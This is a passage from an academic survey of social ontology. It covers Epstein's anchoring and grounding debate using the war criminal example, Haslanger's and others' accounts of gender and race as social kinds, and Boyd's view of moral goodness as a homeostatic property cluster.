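4. If a non-modal fact has grounds at all, then other non-modal facts fully ground it.

In the world that premise 2 describes, facts about what Mladic did there must be enough to ground his being a war criminal. The treaties and customs can't be among the grounds, because that world doesn't contain them. If they still help explain why he is a war criminal, they must do so in some other way, which Epstein calls anchoring.

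Premise 2 needs the most defence. Epstein starts with Genghis Khan, who ordered the slaughter of Nishapur more than seven hundred years before the Geneva Conventions of 1949. He thinks Genghis was a war criminal because the category applies retroactively. Not every legal category does. According to Epstein, the rules that anchored *insider trader* in 1934 applied only from then on, so someone who traded on inside information in 1933 wasn't an insider trader.

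Genghis's case isn't enough by itself, because a fact can have grounds at other times. A mark in the mud is a footprint now partly because a foot struck the ground earlier. Epstein therefore imagines a world that ended in 1500, in which Genghis had a brother called Chuck who committed similar atrocities. Nobody there ever signs a Geneva Convention, but Epstein says Chuck is still a war criminal.

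It is natural to agree about Chuck, but the argument also needs premise 1 to apply to him. For that, our treaties have to help explain why Chuck is a war criminal in his world, not just why we have a category we can apply to him.

### Schaffer's two replies

Schaffer (2019), in *Anchoring as Grounding*, argues that anchoring is a form of grounding because it behaves like other grounding relations. On this view, the full grounds of Mladic's being a war criminal include both his atrocities and the facts that set up the kind *war criminal*. Schaffer's theory is simpler than Epstein's because it needs only one relation.

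Schaffer accepts that there are war criminals in worlds without treaties, though he could have denied it. He looks for the mistake elsewhere.

His *definitions reply* rejects premise 1. Perhaps the treaties only gave the English term "war criminal" its meaning. Given that meaning, Chuck is a war criminal by definition, just as an unmarried man in a world without English is a bachelor by definition. The treaties would explain why we use the term as we do, but wouldn't explain anything about Chuck.

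Epstein argues that nobody simply stipulated what a war crime is. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court has an article that appears to define war crimes, but under another article judges must draw on sources beyond the written statutes. Nobody could discover what those sources contain by reflecting on a definition.

Epstein also describes a kind that had no name until he coined the term "un-American food". It includes dogs, cats, rats and most insects, which Americans considered taboo to eat long before then. He thinks a world inhabited only by dogs would be full of un-American food, just as a world of pigs without people would be full of unkosher food. If the definitions reply were right, the kind could not have applied to other worlds until someone had introduced a term for it.

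Schaffer himself has doubts about this reply. Asya Passinsky pointed out to him that, by his account of social construction, kinds with stipulated definitions wouldn't be socially constructed. Legal, racial and gender kinds would then not be socially constructed either, which he is reluctant to accept.

His *relations reply* rejects premise 3. Robert Wadlow, who was alive in 1940, was taller than Schaffer is now, so a fact about 1940 and a fact about the present together ground the comparison. Schaffer thinks Hagrid, from the Harry Potter books, is also taller than he is, although Hagrid belongs to another world. Similarly, being a war criminal might be a relation between a person and a rule, in which case Chuck could stand in that relation to a rule in our world.

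Epstein objects that being a lamp or a war criminal doesn't seem to be a relation to a rule. He adds that comparisons between worlds are unusual, and that we normally need complicated sentences to make them clear. His more serious objection is that Schaffer has to say which rule applies in which world. If our rule applies in some cases and the local rule in others, the conditions for being a barista could change as we look for baristas in modern Italy and ancient Egypt, but Epstein thinks they stay the same. If our practices had been different, they would have set up a different kind, and we could look for members of that kind everywhere too.

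This is a good objection to treating all social kinds as relations to rules, but Epstein's own example of un-American food fits Schaffer's reply fairly well. Calling dogs in an otherwise empty world un-American food is odd unless it means that Americans in our world refuse to eat that sort of thing. Being a war criminal seems less like this, because we care more about what the person did than about whose rules we are applying.

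### Can grounding do all the work?

In *Comments on Brian Epstein's The Ant Trap*, Hawley (2016) finds the contrast between anchors and grounds useful for distinguishing groups that create themselves from groups whose members have had a status imposed on them by outsiders, sometimes unjustly. But she recommends treating anchors as another kind of ground.

Hawley uses a simplified theory of money, in which a piece of paper called Billy is a dollar because the Bureau of Engraving and Printing printed it. Being printed by the Bureau is sufficient for being a dollar because people collectively accept the Bureau's authority. She suggests that their acceptance grounds the rule that paper printed by the Bureau is a dollar (the "frame principle"), and that this rule and Billy's origin together ground Billy's being a dollar.

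Epstein argued that including acceptance among the grounds leads to a regress. Suppose people collectively accept that being printed by the Bureau grounds a bill's being a dollar. If their acceptance is also one of the grounds, then what they accept is false, because printing alone isn't sufficient. If they instead accept that printing and their acceptance together are the grounds, the same problem arises for this new acceptance. Hawley replies that people need only accept that bills printed by the Bureau are dollars, which leaves open what grounds what. This is convincing, since hardly anyone who uses dollars has an opinion about grounding.

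Hawley also points out that we don't always apply our own categories to other situations. She thinks Billy will stop being a dollar when humanity dies out, even though it will still be true that the Bureau printed it. Many historians try to use only "actors' categories", the concepts available to the people they study. They would ask whether Caligula broke whatever laws of war existed in his time, and would think it anachronistic to ask whether he was a war criminal in our sense.

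Epstein accepts that both ways of talking make sense. But he thinks one legitimate case like Chuck's is enough for his argument, however many cases there are in which the anchors are present. He adds that the two relations connect different things. Grounds determine a fact, such as Billy's being a dollar, while anchors determine how facts of that sort get their grounds. Hawley can answer this second point, because on her view the frame principle can itself have grounds.

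Mari Mikkola doubts that social ontology needs the notion of grounding, let alone anchoring. She also takes Epstein to mean that a frame principle stays the same while the grounding conditions differ from world to world. Epstein replies that the conditions stay fixed too, and only the facts that satisfy them vary. Chuck and Mladic committed different atrocities, but both meet the same conditions. This reply clears up the misunderstanding, but it gives someone who distrusts grounding little reason to accept anchoring, a second relation modelled on it.

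Raven (2024), in *Etic Theorizing Unanchored*, grants that Genghis Khan would have been a war criminal without the Geneva Conventions, and argues that grounding can still do all the work. Let A be the proposition that the Conventions are in force, and R the rule that being a war criminal consists in meeting the conditions they actually state. Let G be the proposition that Genghis ordered the slaughter, and S that he is a war criminal. Writing < for "fully grounds", ≺ for "partly grounds" and ◇ for "possibly", Raven needs two claims:

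A < R

◇(¬A ∧ R ∧ (G ≺ S))

The upper line means that the Conventions ground the rule. The lower line means that there is a possible world without the Conventions where the rule still applies and Genghis's order helps to make him a war criminal. Neither line requires a fact in one world to ground a fact in another.

Raven uses an analogy to explain how a rule could hold in a world where nobody made it. On some views, if Socrates had never existed, there would have been no proposition about him to assert. We can still describe that possibility from our world and truly say that Socrates doesn't exist in it. In the same way, we can apply a rule from our world to Chuck's, where nobody could state it.

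Raven's proposal seems better than either of Schaffer's, because it doesn't turn *war criminal* into a hidden relation or a mere matter of definition. Oddly, though, the rule must be necessary in some sense to apply to every world, yet it is necessary only because of a treaty that might never have existed. Standard modal logic rules this out, because it includes the principle that whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary. Raven suggests that social rules may involve a distinctive kind of necessity, but leaves the details to others.

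### What this means for whether a kind is real

Whether anchoring is a type of grounding makes little difference to whether social kinds are real. Epstein and Schaffer agree that Chuck is a war criminal, and their disagreement would not change a sociologist's predictions about war criminals. Hawley's abstract describes the distinction between anchoring and grounding as "not crucial to his project", which seems right.

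What the anchors are matters more. If a stipulation alone settled what war crimes are, people who knew it would have nothing to discover about the conditions, but if customs and court decisions also help to settle it, a whole community could be mistaken. The truism about war isn't a counterexample to Thomasson, because it gives a necessary condition for a war crime, not a sufficient one. But people might all take a statute at face value when a long line of court decisions had created an exception to it. Thomasson could reply that they accepted the exception by accepting the courts' authority. They would then have accepted a condition that they couldn't state and might sincerely deny, which would make the privilege she grants them much less impressive.

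The grounds also matter because they determine whether the members have anything else in common. Haslanger separates the "glue" that unifies a kind from the "frame" that people choose to pick out a grouping for some purpose. The commission supplied a frame. Light dogs are easier to trample than heavy ones, but nothing special happens at 20 pounds, so weight supports the prediction and the official limit does not. The limit could later give the group some glue. If little dogs played only with one another for years, they might become more nervous around big dogs than dogs of the same weight in other towns are.

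Epstein calls *war criminal* a real kind, but his argument mainly shows that people can investigate its boundary. To learn whether the kind is also projectible, a criminologist would have to find out whether war criminals tend to share anything beyond having committed war crimes.

If Epstein is right about Chuck, some social kinds have members even in worlds where nobody has the relevant attitudes. It is therefore also too simple to say that social kinds exist only where people have certain attitudes or practices. But this is a weak sort of independence from minds. There are little dogs in worlds without people, because we can apply a 20-pound limit to any dog we can describe. Anyone who argues that cruelty would be wrong even in a society that approved of it needs to say whether she means a stronger independence than this.

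### Kinds that practice anchors first

Americans were already refusing to eat certain things before the category "un-American food" had a name, and those refusals set its boundaries. *Kinds Before Their Concepts* calls social kinds *opaque* when they don't depend on anyone thinking about them, and uses the phrase "practical anchoring" in connection with the history of race.

Clerks, judges and landowners in a colony might begin to treat people differently according to their ancestry, letting only some inherit land and testify in court. They might do this even if nobody has a theory of race or a single word for the groups, and each official is only following the practice of the office. In Epstein's terms, these practices could already anchor a kind, and a person's ancestry could ground her membership in it.

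A historian who says so has to guard against reading a later category back into the records, which is the anachronism that worries Hawley. The historian could check whether separate offices classified people the same way, and whether a person's classification in court predicted how they would fare in a land dispute. If so, the kind would help explain who ended up with the land. Calling Genghis Khan a war criminal explains nothing comparable about the thirteenth century, because nobody then treated him as one.

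## How can gender and race be real if beliefs about them are false?

After a few generations, the officials of such a colony might come to believe that the groups into which their offices had sorted people were natural. They would be wrong, but by acting on this belief they could help keep the groups apart, like the employers in Mallon's account of social roles.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Metaphysics* describes a large body of work on gender, race and sexuality that develops the theme that myths about nature sustain social hierarchies. Some philosophers conclude that there are no races, because nothing in the world fits what people believe about them. Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, agrees that no racial genes account for the bodies and cultures people associate with different races, and points out that Brazilians and Americans have different criteria for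 who counts as Black. But she concludes that race is real and that people are mistaken about what sort of thing it is. In her view, race and gender are both positions in a network of social relations.

### Haslanger's definitions

Haslanger uses "male" and "female" for sex, and "man" and "woman" for gender. On her account, a person S is a woman if and only if S meets three conditions:

1. People regularly and for the most part observe or imagine S to have bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction.
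2. Under the dominant ideology of S's society, these features mark S as someone who ought to occupy certain social positions, and those positions are in fact subordinate.
3. S's meeting these conditions plays a role in S's systematic subordination, so that S's position is oppressive in at least one respect.

The word "imagine" allows a person to be a woman without having a female body. The ideology doesn't have to describe women's positions as inferior. It might praise women as natural carers, as long as the carers end up with less money or power. A woman can be very privileged overall if she is worse off in some respect partly because people take her to be female.

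Haslanger defines a man as someone whom people take to be male and who is systematically privileged in some respect as a result. She allows that a man may not function as a man in every context. When police in the United States target a Black man for violence partly because he is male, being male gives him no advantage there. He doesn't function as a woman either, because nobody is treating him as female.

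Haslanger's account of race has the same structure. A group is racialised in some context if its members are the people whom others take, from their bodies, to have ancestors from a certain region, and if this marks them out for positions that are in fact subordinate or privileged. Being marked out in this way must also contribute to their subordination or privilege. White Americans are therefore a racialised group, as Black Americans are. Italians and the Irish used to be racialised in the United States but no longer are. Haslanger suggests calling a group an ethnicity, not a race, if people associate it with a region but don't rank it.

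These definitions explain how gender and race can be real even if beliefs about them are false. The ideology may be wrong about what women or Black people are naturally like, but people do hold it, and it affects who gets which jobs. A sociologist could describe both facts without sharing the beliefs.

An obvious objection is that some females may not be subordinate to anyone. Haslanger doubts that there are many, but accepts that they wouldn't be women in her sense. She thinks feminists should hope for a day when there are no more women in this sense, though there would still be females. She also defines gender more broadly, so that there could be genders without a hierarchy, for example if a just society gave medical entitlements to people with certain kinds of body.

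### What the words refer to

Most people would reject these definitions as accounts of what they mean by "woman" or "Black". Haslanger (2005) replies in *What Are We Talking About?* that people can be wrong about what their own words refer to. In one of her examples, her son's school officially counted a child as tardy if he arrived after the 8:25 bell. But on Wednesdays her son's teacher didn't hand in the attendance sheet until after the first period, so her son assured her that "no one is ever tardy on Wednesdays". Haslanger calls the official concept the manifest one and the concept that people apply in practice the operative one. She thinks the manifest concepts of race and gender are biological and the operative ones are social.

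She supports this with semantic externalism, the view that what our words mean depends partly on our surroundings. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup. People there who say "water" are talking about that liquid, even if they know no chemistry.

Haslanger extends this idea from chemical kinds to what she calls objective types, which are sets of things with more unity than a random collection. What unites them can be a relation to people. High school graduates and red things are both objective types. On her view, words for such types can work as "gold" does on the causal theory of reference, by picking out whatever type the clear cases belong to. Suppose most people in a community think evergreens are plants with needles. If the gardeners use the word to keep track of plants that stay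 green all winter, then hollies are evergreens and most people are mistaken about what evergreens are.

It is doubtful whether externalism applies to race. Someone who points at a river and says "water" can leave it to chemists to find out what the liquid is, but people who use racial terms may intend to pick out a biological division. Haslanger allows speakers to specify what kind of type they mean, such as a type of liquid. If they specify a biological type and there isn't one, they seem to have referred to nothing. "Witch" is a word like this. The women whom villagers accused of witchcraft shared a social position, since their neighbours feared them and sometimes killed them, but we still say that there were no witches, rather than that witches were women in that position.

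Haslanger could answer with another example. People once took it for granted that whales were fish, and when they gave up this belief they didn't conclude that there were no whales. So a belief can be widespread and firmly held without being part of what a word means. To find out whether "race" is more like "witch" or "whale", we could look at what speakers say once they learn the biology. But philosophers who agree about the biology still disagree about whether there are races, so past usage may not settle the matter. The groups exist whether or not we call them races. Someone who says that there are no races can still accept that people sort one another by supposed ancestry, with all the effects that Haslanger describes, and will simply want another name for the groups.

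Gender raises a different problem for the externalist argument. The people most speakers would give as clear examples of women share a type of body as well as a social position. Haslanger suggests that when the examples share several types, the word may refer by default to the most unified one. For "woman", that could easily be sex. Some philosophers also think an account of race should include biology, and Haslanger (2013) names Kitcher and Andreasen among them. She is inclined to believe that the social category is the only reasonable answer in some cases, but she doesn't fully defend this. Externalism allows a social reading of "woman", but Haslanger needs another reason to prefer it.

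### Choosing a concept for a purpose

Her reason is practical. In 2000 she asked which concepts of gender and race would help people fight injustice, a method she later called ameliorative analysis. She first asks what legitimate purposes a concept could serve, then looks for the concept that would serve them best. One of her purposes is to explain why inequalities between males and females persist. She thinks a concept that picks out the people whom society subordinates on the basis of supposed sex suits this purpose well. If someone else insists on keeping the word "woman" for another concept, she is willing to use a different word.

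Theorists don't invent gender, even though Haslanger writes that "the world by itself can't tell us what gender is". Their purpose determines which question to ask, and the world determines the answer. In her 2015 paper, *Theorizing with a Purpose*, Haslanger imagines an infertility specialist and an intersex teenager who want to know what sex is for different reasons. They may reasonably draw the boundary in different places, but each boundary must track something in the world that is relevant to their question.

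She suggests replacing the idea of natural kinds with that of explanatory kinds, the kinds that play a role in good explanations. For example, cockapoos don't shed much because breeders wanted a dog with hair instead of fur, since many people are allergic to dog fur. This is a good explanation, even though it refers to human preferences. If good explanations sometimes require mind-dependent kinds, we have as much reason to accept those kinds as any others.

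Barnes (2016), in *Realism and social structure*, argues that Haslanger is a metaphysical realist, meaning that she takes disputes about gender to be about the world and not just about our concepts. Barnes rejects a deflationist reading of Haslanger, on which there are many equally good ways to divide up society and we should pick the one that best promotes justice. She objects that a politically useful theory could then never be false. She thinks some clearly could be, and suggests that the idea of a female essence may have been a useful falsehood for second-wave feminists. Haslanger also rejects biological accounts of gender because they misdescribe society, and not only because they do harm.

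Barnes compares social structures to the ruts in a dirt road. Wagons make the ruts by taking the same path again and again. Once the ruts are deep, they explain why the next wagon takes that path, because it is hard to drive anywhere else. The ruts are real even though they could have formed somewhere else or not at all. Barnes uses this point against the philosopher Theodore Sider, who ties the reality of a division to its independence from human history or interests. She thinks gender and race are real divisions that people made, and that Sider's account of realism is too narrow because it excludes them.

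This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that contingent divisions can't be real. Whether a particular category resembles a rut is partly an empirical question, and the self-perpetuating housing segregation that Mallon describes is strong evidence that race does. Barnes makes a much broader claim about gender, that a common structure explains why women are subordinate across so many cultures. But if the structure just is the pattern of privileging males and disadvantaging females, it can't explain why societies that never had contact share that pattern. Explaining that would take something like the model Guala uses for matriliny.

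### Properties that people confer

Ásta, whose idea of conferred statuses Mason discussed, gives other people's judgments a larger role. She argues that people have social properties because others confer them, usually while trying to track some further property. A baseball umpire tries to judge where a pitch went, but his call makes it a strike even if he misjudged the ball. Similarly, people may confer a gender on someone while trying to track her anatomy, self-presentation or family role. People in a clinic may be trying to track a different property from people in a nightclub, so her gender can change as she goes from one to the other.

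Barnes counts this view, unlike Haslanger's, among those on which we project distinctions onto the world. But the two accounts agree about a good deal, including that someone whom everyone mistakes for a member of a group may end up with that group's social position. Haslanger accepts this for race, and says that people who pass as members of another race don't belong to their ancestors' racialised group.

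Conferral explains face-to-face treatment well, as when a landlord sees an applicant, judges that she is Black and tells her that the flat has gone. Conferral explains less about a family that has little wealth because a bank refused the grandparents a mortgage in 1950. The grandchildren inherit less even if nobody makes a new judgment about them. Haslanger's account covers such cases more easily because it concerns how whole systems distribute advantages as well as how people see one another.

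### Genders as lineages

Bach (2016), in *Social Categories are Natural Kinds, not Objective Types*, objects that too many groupings count as objective types. The things on Haslanger's desk form one, and so do things that weigh exactly ten pounds, which are as little use for prediction as Khalidi's one-kilogram objects. Bach thinks genders are historical kinds of the sort Millikan described. Parents, schools and peers bring up a girl in ways that make her a copy of earlier women, and this makes her a woman. It also explains why women tend to resemble one another in their behavior and jobs. A woman might have none of the typical traits and still belong to the lineage.

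Bach argues that classifying by objective types is empirically inadequate when achieving our practical goals depends on tracking causes accurately, there is good evidence for natural kinds in the area, and using the objective types would hide generalisations or possibilities that the natural kinds would reveal. He thinks such a classification is also politically inadequate, because people who misunderstand the causes of an injustice will struggle to change it.

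Bach accepts that objective types are sometimes fine to use. Someone who wants a colourful shelf can sort records by the colour of their sleeves. Doctors can use the category *pathogen*, which includes both tapeworms and streptococcus, because it doesn't stop them from learning about each species. But Bach thinks Haslanger's definition hides something important. A lineage can lose a trait and survive, so men and women could continue to exist in an equal society. Haslanger's definition rules this out. Bach compares her to an army doctor in the American Civil War who has seen only gangrenous feet and decides that soldiers' feet are gangrenous by nature.

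The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because a doctor needs the concept of gangrene as well as the concept of a foot. Similarly, a researcher can use Haslanger's concept to study who is subordinate and Bach's to study how people learn to be men and women. The researcher would overlook something only by giving up one of the two. Haslanger could also agree that the lineages might outlast the hierarchy. She would only deny that their members would still be women in her sense, which is mostly a disagreement about the word "women".

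As Godman concluded, lineages don't unite the people whom unrelated gender systems classify as women. Haslanger's definition does, so it is better suited to asking why so many different societies subordinate females.

Bach is right, though, that putting subordination into the definition has a drawback. No survey could reveal that women in Haslanger's sense are subordinate, because that is true by definition. Researchers can still discover how many females meet the definition, and whether those who earn less because of their supposed sex also do more housework or receive worse medical care. If these disadvantages go together for a reason, Haslanger's category picks out a real kind. Otherwise, it is still an objective type, but it supports few predictions.

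In *Real Kinds in Real Time*, Bach says that norms discouraging men from admitting they are suffering have probably contributed to the opioid epidemic in North America. A researcher who thought of men only as people whom society privileges would have little reason to look for this. Bach accepts that political values can properly guide how we change social kinds, which new ones we create and what we call them, but he thinks they should have very little influence on our account of which kinds exist now.

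### Whom the definition leaves out

Jenkins (2016) objects in *Amelioration and inclusion* that Haslanger's definition excludes many trans women, and considers four situations a trans woman might be in. She may keep her identity private, so everyone takes her for a man. She may present herself as a woman while those around her see a man pretending. People may accept her as a woman because they think she has the bodily features they associate with females. Or they may accept her because of how she presents herself, whatever they think about her body, as often happens in trans communities. Haslanger's definition counts her as functioning as a woman only if people take her to have those bodily features and this contributes to her subordination.

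Jenkins doesn't argue for her premise that trans women are women, and someone who rejects it won't see this result as a flaw. But Haslanger can't easily ignore the objection, because one of her stated aims is to take women's agency seriously, and Jenkins thinks this includes respecting how trans women identify themselves.

A defender of Haslanger's definition could say that it describes an oppressive system without endorsing that system, and that part of what is wrong with the system may be that it doesn't treat trans women as women. Jenkins replies that Haslanger makes social position the primary sense of gender, so trans women would still be women only in a secondary sense. Kirkland (2019), in *Feminist Aims and a Trans-Inclusive Definition of “Woman”*, objects that Jenkins hasn't explained why excluding trans women who don't pass conflicts with feminist aims. Jenkins does say that excluding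 them would push them to the margins of feminist politics. That would follow if feminists organised around Haslanger's definition, but Haslanger offered it as a resource to use judiciously, not as a rule for every context.

Changing the bodily condition wouldn't solve the problem. A definition that covered people whom others believe to have a female gender identity would still leave out a trans woman who has told nobody about her identity. Jenkins therefore proposes two equally important concepts of gender. Gender as class is close to Haslanger's concept. Gender as identity depends on a person's internal "map" for finding her way through social life. Someone with a female gender identity takes the norms for women to apply to her, even if she breaks them. For example, she may refuse to shave her legs but still experience this as breaking a rule that applies to her.

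Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *How to Solve the Gender Inclusion Problem*, thinks two concepts are not enough. He follows Barnes in noting that some women with severe cognitive disabilities may have no such map, although people treat them as women and they are at especially high risk of sexual abuse. On Jenkins's view, such a woman and a trans woman whom everyone takes for a man may not share a gender in any single sense. Kirk-Giannini proposes that a person's gender depends on their identity if they have one, and otherwise on how others treat them. He admits that this is less simple than rival views, but points out that in some places a couple can likewise become married either through a ceremony or by living together long enough.

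Kirk-Giannini's proposal gives a single answer to the question of who is a woman, for those who share his aims, but it is less clear that it identifies a single real kind. To explain why some trans men experience misogyny, he has to say that people treat them as women, which relies on social position and not on his combined category. Jenkins's two concepts are more useful for prediction. To predict how an employer will treat a trans woman who keeps her identity private, we need to know what the employer takes her to be, but whether she will feel that an advertisement for women's razors is addressed to her depends on her identity.

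## Is moral goodness a property cluster of the kind Boyd described?

Haslanger proposed her definitions of gender and race to help people fight injustice. Sociologists can discover how segregated a city is, but many philosophers doubt that anyone could discover the injustice of segregation in the same way. In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) argues that moral discovery is possible because moral goodness is a homeostatic property cluster, like a biological species.

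Boyd and Nicholas Sturgeon both taught at Cornell University, and philosophers call their position Cornell realism. It is a version of moral naturalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* defines as the view that moral facts are natural and "stance-independent", meaning roughly that they don't depend on anyone's attitudes towards them. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that goodness can't be a natural property such as pleasantness, because we can always sensibly ask whether pleasant things are good. Cornell realists reply that two words can stand for the same property without meaning the same thing, which is why people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O. In *Ethical naturalism*, Sturgeon (2006) argues that moral properties are real by pointing to what they cause and explain.

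### Do moral facts explain anything?

Gilbert Harman's *The Nature of Morality* (1977) questions whether moral facts explain what we observe. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton". Her observation supports her theory because the best explanation of it is that a proton did go by. Harman compares her to someone who turns a corner, sees some youths set fire to a cat, and immediately thinks that this is wrong. He thinks we can explain that thought by mentioning the burning cat and the observer's upbringing, without adding that the act really was wrong.

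Sturgeon replied in *Moral Explanations* (1985) that people often explain events by moral facts. Hitler's depravity helps to explain why he ordered the murder of millions, and those orders are why we think he was depraved. Sturgeon tests this explanation by asking what would have happened if Hitler hadn't been depraved. Hitler wouldn't have given the orders, and we wouldn't judge him as we do. So his character made a difference to our judgment, much as the proton did to the physicist's.

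A sceptic can say that Hitler's hatred and his indifference to suffering explain all of this, and that "depraved" only expresses what we think of them. Sturgeon's test assumes that such traits make a person depraved. But the physicist also relies on a theory about what protons do in cloud chambers, so Harman can't reject moral explanations just because they rest on background assumptions. Sturgeon still hasn't shown that "depraved" explains anything that "full of hatred" doesn't. It would if depraved people shared other traits for a reason, so that learning that a man is depraved helped us predict how he would treat his friends.

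Some psychological evidence suggests that character is a weak basis for such predictions. In an experiment John Darley and Daniel Batson published in 1973, seminary students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered to help, compared with 10% of those told to hurry. *Moral Character, Moral Behavior*, a chapter on character and circumstance, opens with Hannah Arendt's remark that many people were like Adolf Eichmann, "terribly and terrifyingly normal". If she was right, depravity may explain Hitler's conduct better than it explains the conduct of the people who carried out his orders.

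Moral explanations can be about actions, policies and social arrangements as well as character. Boyd's theory covers the goodness of all of these, and it gives a reason why calling them good might be informative.

### Needs, goods and mechanisms

Boyd starts with important human needs. Some are physical or medical, and others are psychological or social. The psychological and social needs probably include love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and intellectual life, and physical recreation. He calls the things that satisfy all these needs human goods, and leaves it to empirical research to find out exactly which needs people have.

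Boyd claims that the goods tend to occur together, partly because they support one another when people have them in moderation. Psychological and social mechanisms also help keep them together. These probably include attitudes of mutual respect, political democracy, egalitarian social relations, customs and rules of courtesy, and access to education and information.

Boyd defines an action, a policy or a character trait as morally good to the extent that it tends to bring about the goods or to develop and sustain the mechanisms. An evening class that teaches adults to read might do both by satisfying an intellectual need and helping the students take part in politics. A law that protects newspapers might satisfy few needs directly but still be good because it gives people access to information.

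The clustering is supposed to hold across a society as well as within one person's life. Boyd claims that a woman's friendships are good for her own health, and he also thinks that meeting one person's needs tends to help meet other people's. This is one reason his theory isn't a form of egoism.

Goods can still conflict. Boyd compares moral practice to designing a car. A good designer balances economy, performance, comfort and durability, and better technology lets her achieve more of all four. Better institutions might do the same for human goods. Public nurseries, for example, can make it easier to combine work with bringing up children.

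Boyd thinks that in some conflicts between goods there may be no fact about which of two actions is better, just as some populations belong to no definite species. The clustering of goods also helps him explain why rival moral theories agree about most actual cases. If the goods usually go together, it makes little difference how much weight a theory gives to each. Philosophers often invent cases in which the goods don't go together, and there the theories give different answers.

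On this view, people learn about goodness by observation, including observation of their own feelings, and political changes serve as experiments. Boyd thinks people couldn't have understood how democracy helps unify human goods until some limited democracies existed, and that only this experience equipped them to see how morally peculiar slavery was. False beliefs about where morality comes from needn't prevent such learning. Biologists before Darwin attributed anatomy to God's design but still discovered a great deal about it.

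### Where minds and practices enter

Boyd's moral realism includes the claim that the truth of moral judgments is "largely independent" of our moral opinions. But goodness as he defines it still depends on minds. His definition includes both goods, such as friendship and the enjoyment of art, and the mechanisms that sustain them, such as mutual respect, and all of these involve mental states. Goodness therefore depends on minds constitutively as well as causally. In Khalidi's classification it would belong with recessions, because goodness too can exist without anyone thinking about it.

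Boyd denies that accepting a moral theory helps to make it true. As in his reply to Hacking about looping effects, he holds that accepting a theory has only ordinary causal effects, a principle he calls "metaphysical innocence". He contrasts this with the view, which he attributes to Thomas Kuhn, that chemists help to construct the causal powers of atoms by adopting a paradigm. Some philosophers would reject this view for atoms but accept it for social facts. Boyd doubts that they can coherently do both, because the case for metaphysical innocence rests on how causation works in general.

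Suppose a village accepts a rule that people should shun widows. If collective acceptance creates moral facts, as Searle thinks it creates money, then the villagers' acceptance of the rule could make shunning widows right there. In Boyd's theory, the rule matters only through its effects. Widows lose their friends and their neighbours' help, and everyone else loses what the widows could have contributed. Shunning them is therefore bad even if every villager, including the widows, approves of it.

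Moral beliefs can change what is good by changing people. A girl who grows up among people who prize honour may come to need their esteem more than she otherwise would. If she later decides that honour is nonsense, insults may still hurt her. Moral teaching helped cause her need for esteem, but her opinion of that teaching doesn't determine whether the need persists.

Mutual respect is a harder case because respecting someone may partly consist in believing that she has a right to be heard, which is a moral belief. If so, some moral beliefs are part of goodness, not just causes of it. Boyd can accept this, because a belief can be part of a good state of affairs without making itself true. For example, a patient's confidence that she will recover may be part of her well-being even if she is wrong.

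People also detect goodness partly through sympathy. Boyd suggests that we usually find out how others are faring by imagining ourselves in their place, which normally makes us care about them. Someone indifferent to morality will therefore probably be bad at recognising moral facts. There are exceptions, such as con artists, who may understand their victims through a theory of how people think. Boyd uses this link between understanding people and caring about them to explain why moral judgments usually motivate us, even though they don't do so by logical necessity.

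Boyd argues that the word "good" refers to the cluster because the cluster causally regulates how people use the word, so that what they say about goodness tends to become truer of the cluster. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons dispute this account of reference with their Moral Twin Earth argument. According to *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022), Brink has proposed instead that moral terms refer to whatever properties people need for justifying characters, actions and institutions to one another.

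Boyd considers a different objection, which some readers find in Marx. In the sixteenth century, many people accepted that kings had a divine right to rule, so perhaps the interests of kings and aristocrats regulated talk about rights. He replies that the doctrine could serve those interests only because people already connected rights with the needs of ordinary people. This is plausible, but it shows only that human needs had some influence on moral language, and the interests of the powerful might have had just as much.

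### Do human goods support one another?

Boyd openly bases his theory on optimistic empirical claims, and research published since 1988 supports some of them. In *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (2010), Julianne Holt-Lunstad, Timothy Smith and Bradley Layton combined 148 studies with more than 300,000 participants and found that people with stronger social relationships had about 50% higher odds of surviving the study period. Some of the causation may run the other way, because illness can also lead people to lose friends. That would still fit Boyd's theory, since he expects goods to affect one another.

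Charles Nelson and colleagues provided better evidence about causes in *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (2007). They randomly assigned young children living in Romanian institutions either to stay there or to move to foster families. At four and a half, the fostered children had an average IQ of about 81, compared with about 73 for the others. The experiment shows that meeting some of a child's needs can help to meet others, though it can't show which parts of foster care helped, because foster care provides many things besides affection.

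Both findings concern how goods fit together within one person's life. Boyd's larger claim is about societies, and the evidence for it is more mixed. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no functioning democracy with a relatively free press has ever had a major famine, because governments that face elections and critical newspapers have reason to act early. That would make democracy the sort of mechanism Boyd describes. But Jean Drèze and Sen observe in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that democratic India had a much higher ordinary death rate than China. They estimate that this difference caused more deaths every eight years or so than the Chinese famine of 1958–61. Democracy seems to have protected Indians from famine without giving them the health care and nutrition that China provided in normal years.

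One of Boyd's examples raises a further difficulty. He says that people could explore their need for art only after some societies had given "some classes at least" enough leisure to make and enjoy it. In classical Athens, slaves did much of the work that made this leisure possible. This arrangement met some people's needs at the expense of others' and lasted for centuries.

Boyd could reply that he expects goods to support one another only when they are in balance, and that in Athens they weren't. This reply is reasonable as long as someone can define balance in advance. If goods count as balanced only when they don't conflict, no society could be a counterexample. Researchers would need an independent measure of balance, such as how equally a society meets its members' needs. They would then have to check whether societies that meet needs more equally also meet them more fully.

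Current evidence supports clustering fairly well within individual lives and much less well across whole societies. If the goods reliably occurred together without mechanisms that kept them together, then on Slater's account of kinds, people could still predict one good from another. But Boyd would have to revise his definition of goodness, because it counts some actions as good for sustaining those mechanisms.

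### Does goodness fit the model?

Even if goods cluster, goodness might not be a kind in the way a species is. *Is Goodness a Homeostatic Property Cluster?* (Michael Rubin, 2008) examines this question, and Boyd reports a difference that Judith Jarvis Thomson pointed out to him. His general account assumes that all the properties in a cluster belong to the same sort of thing, such as an organism, but the moral cluster mixes properties of individuals, relationships and whole societies. Boyd answers that species are like this too, because some of the properties that define a species belong to populations.

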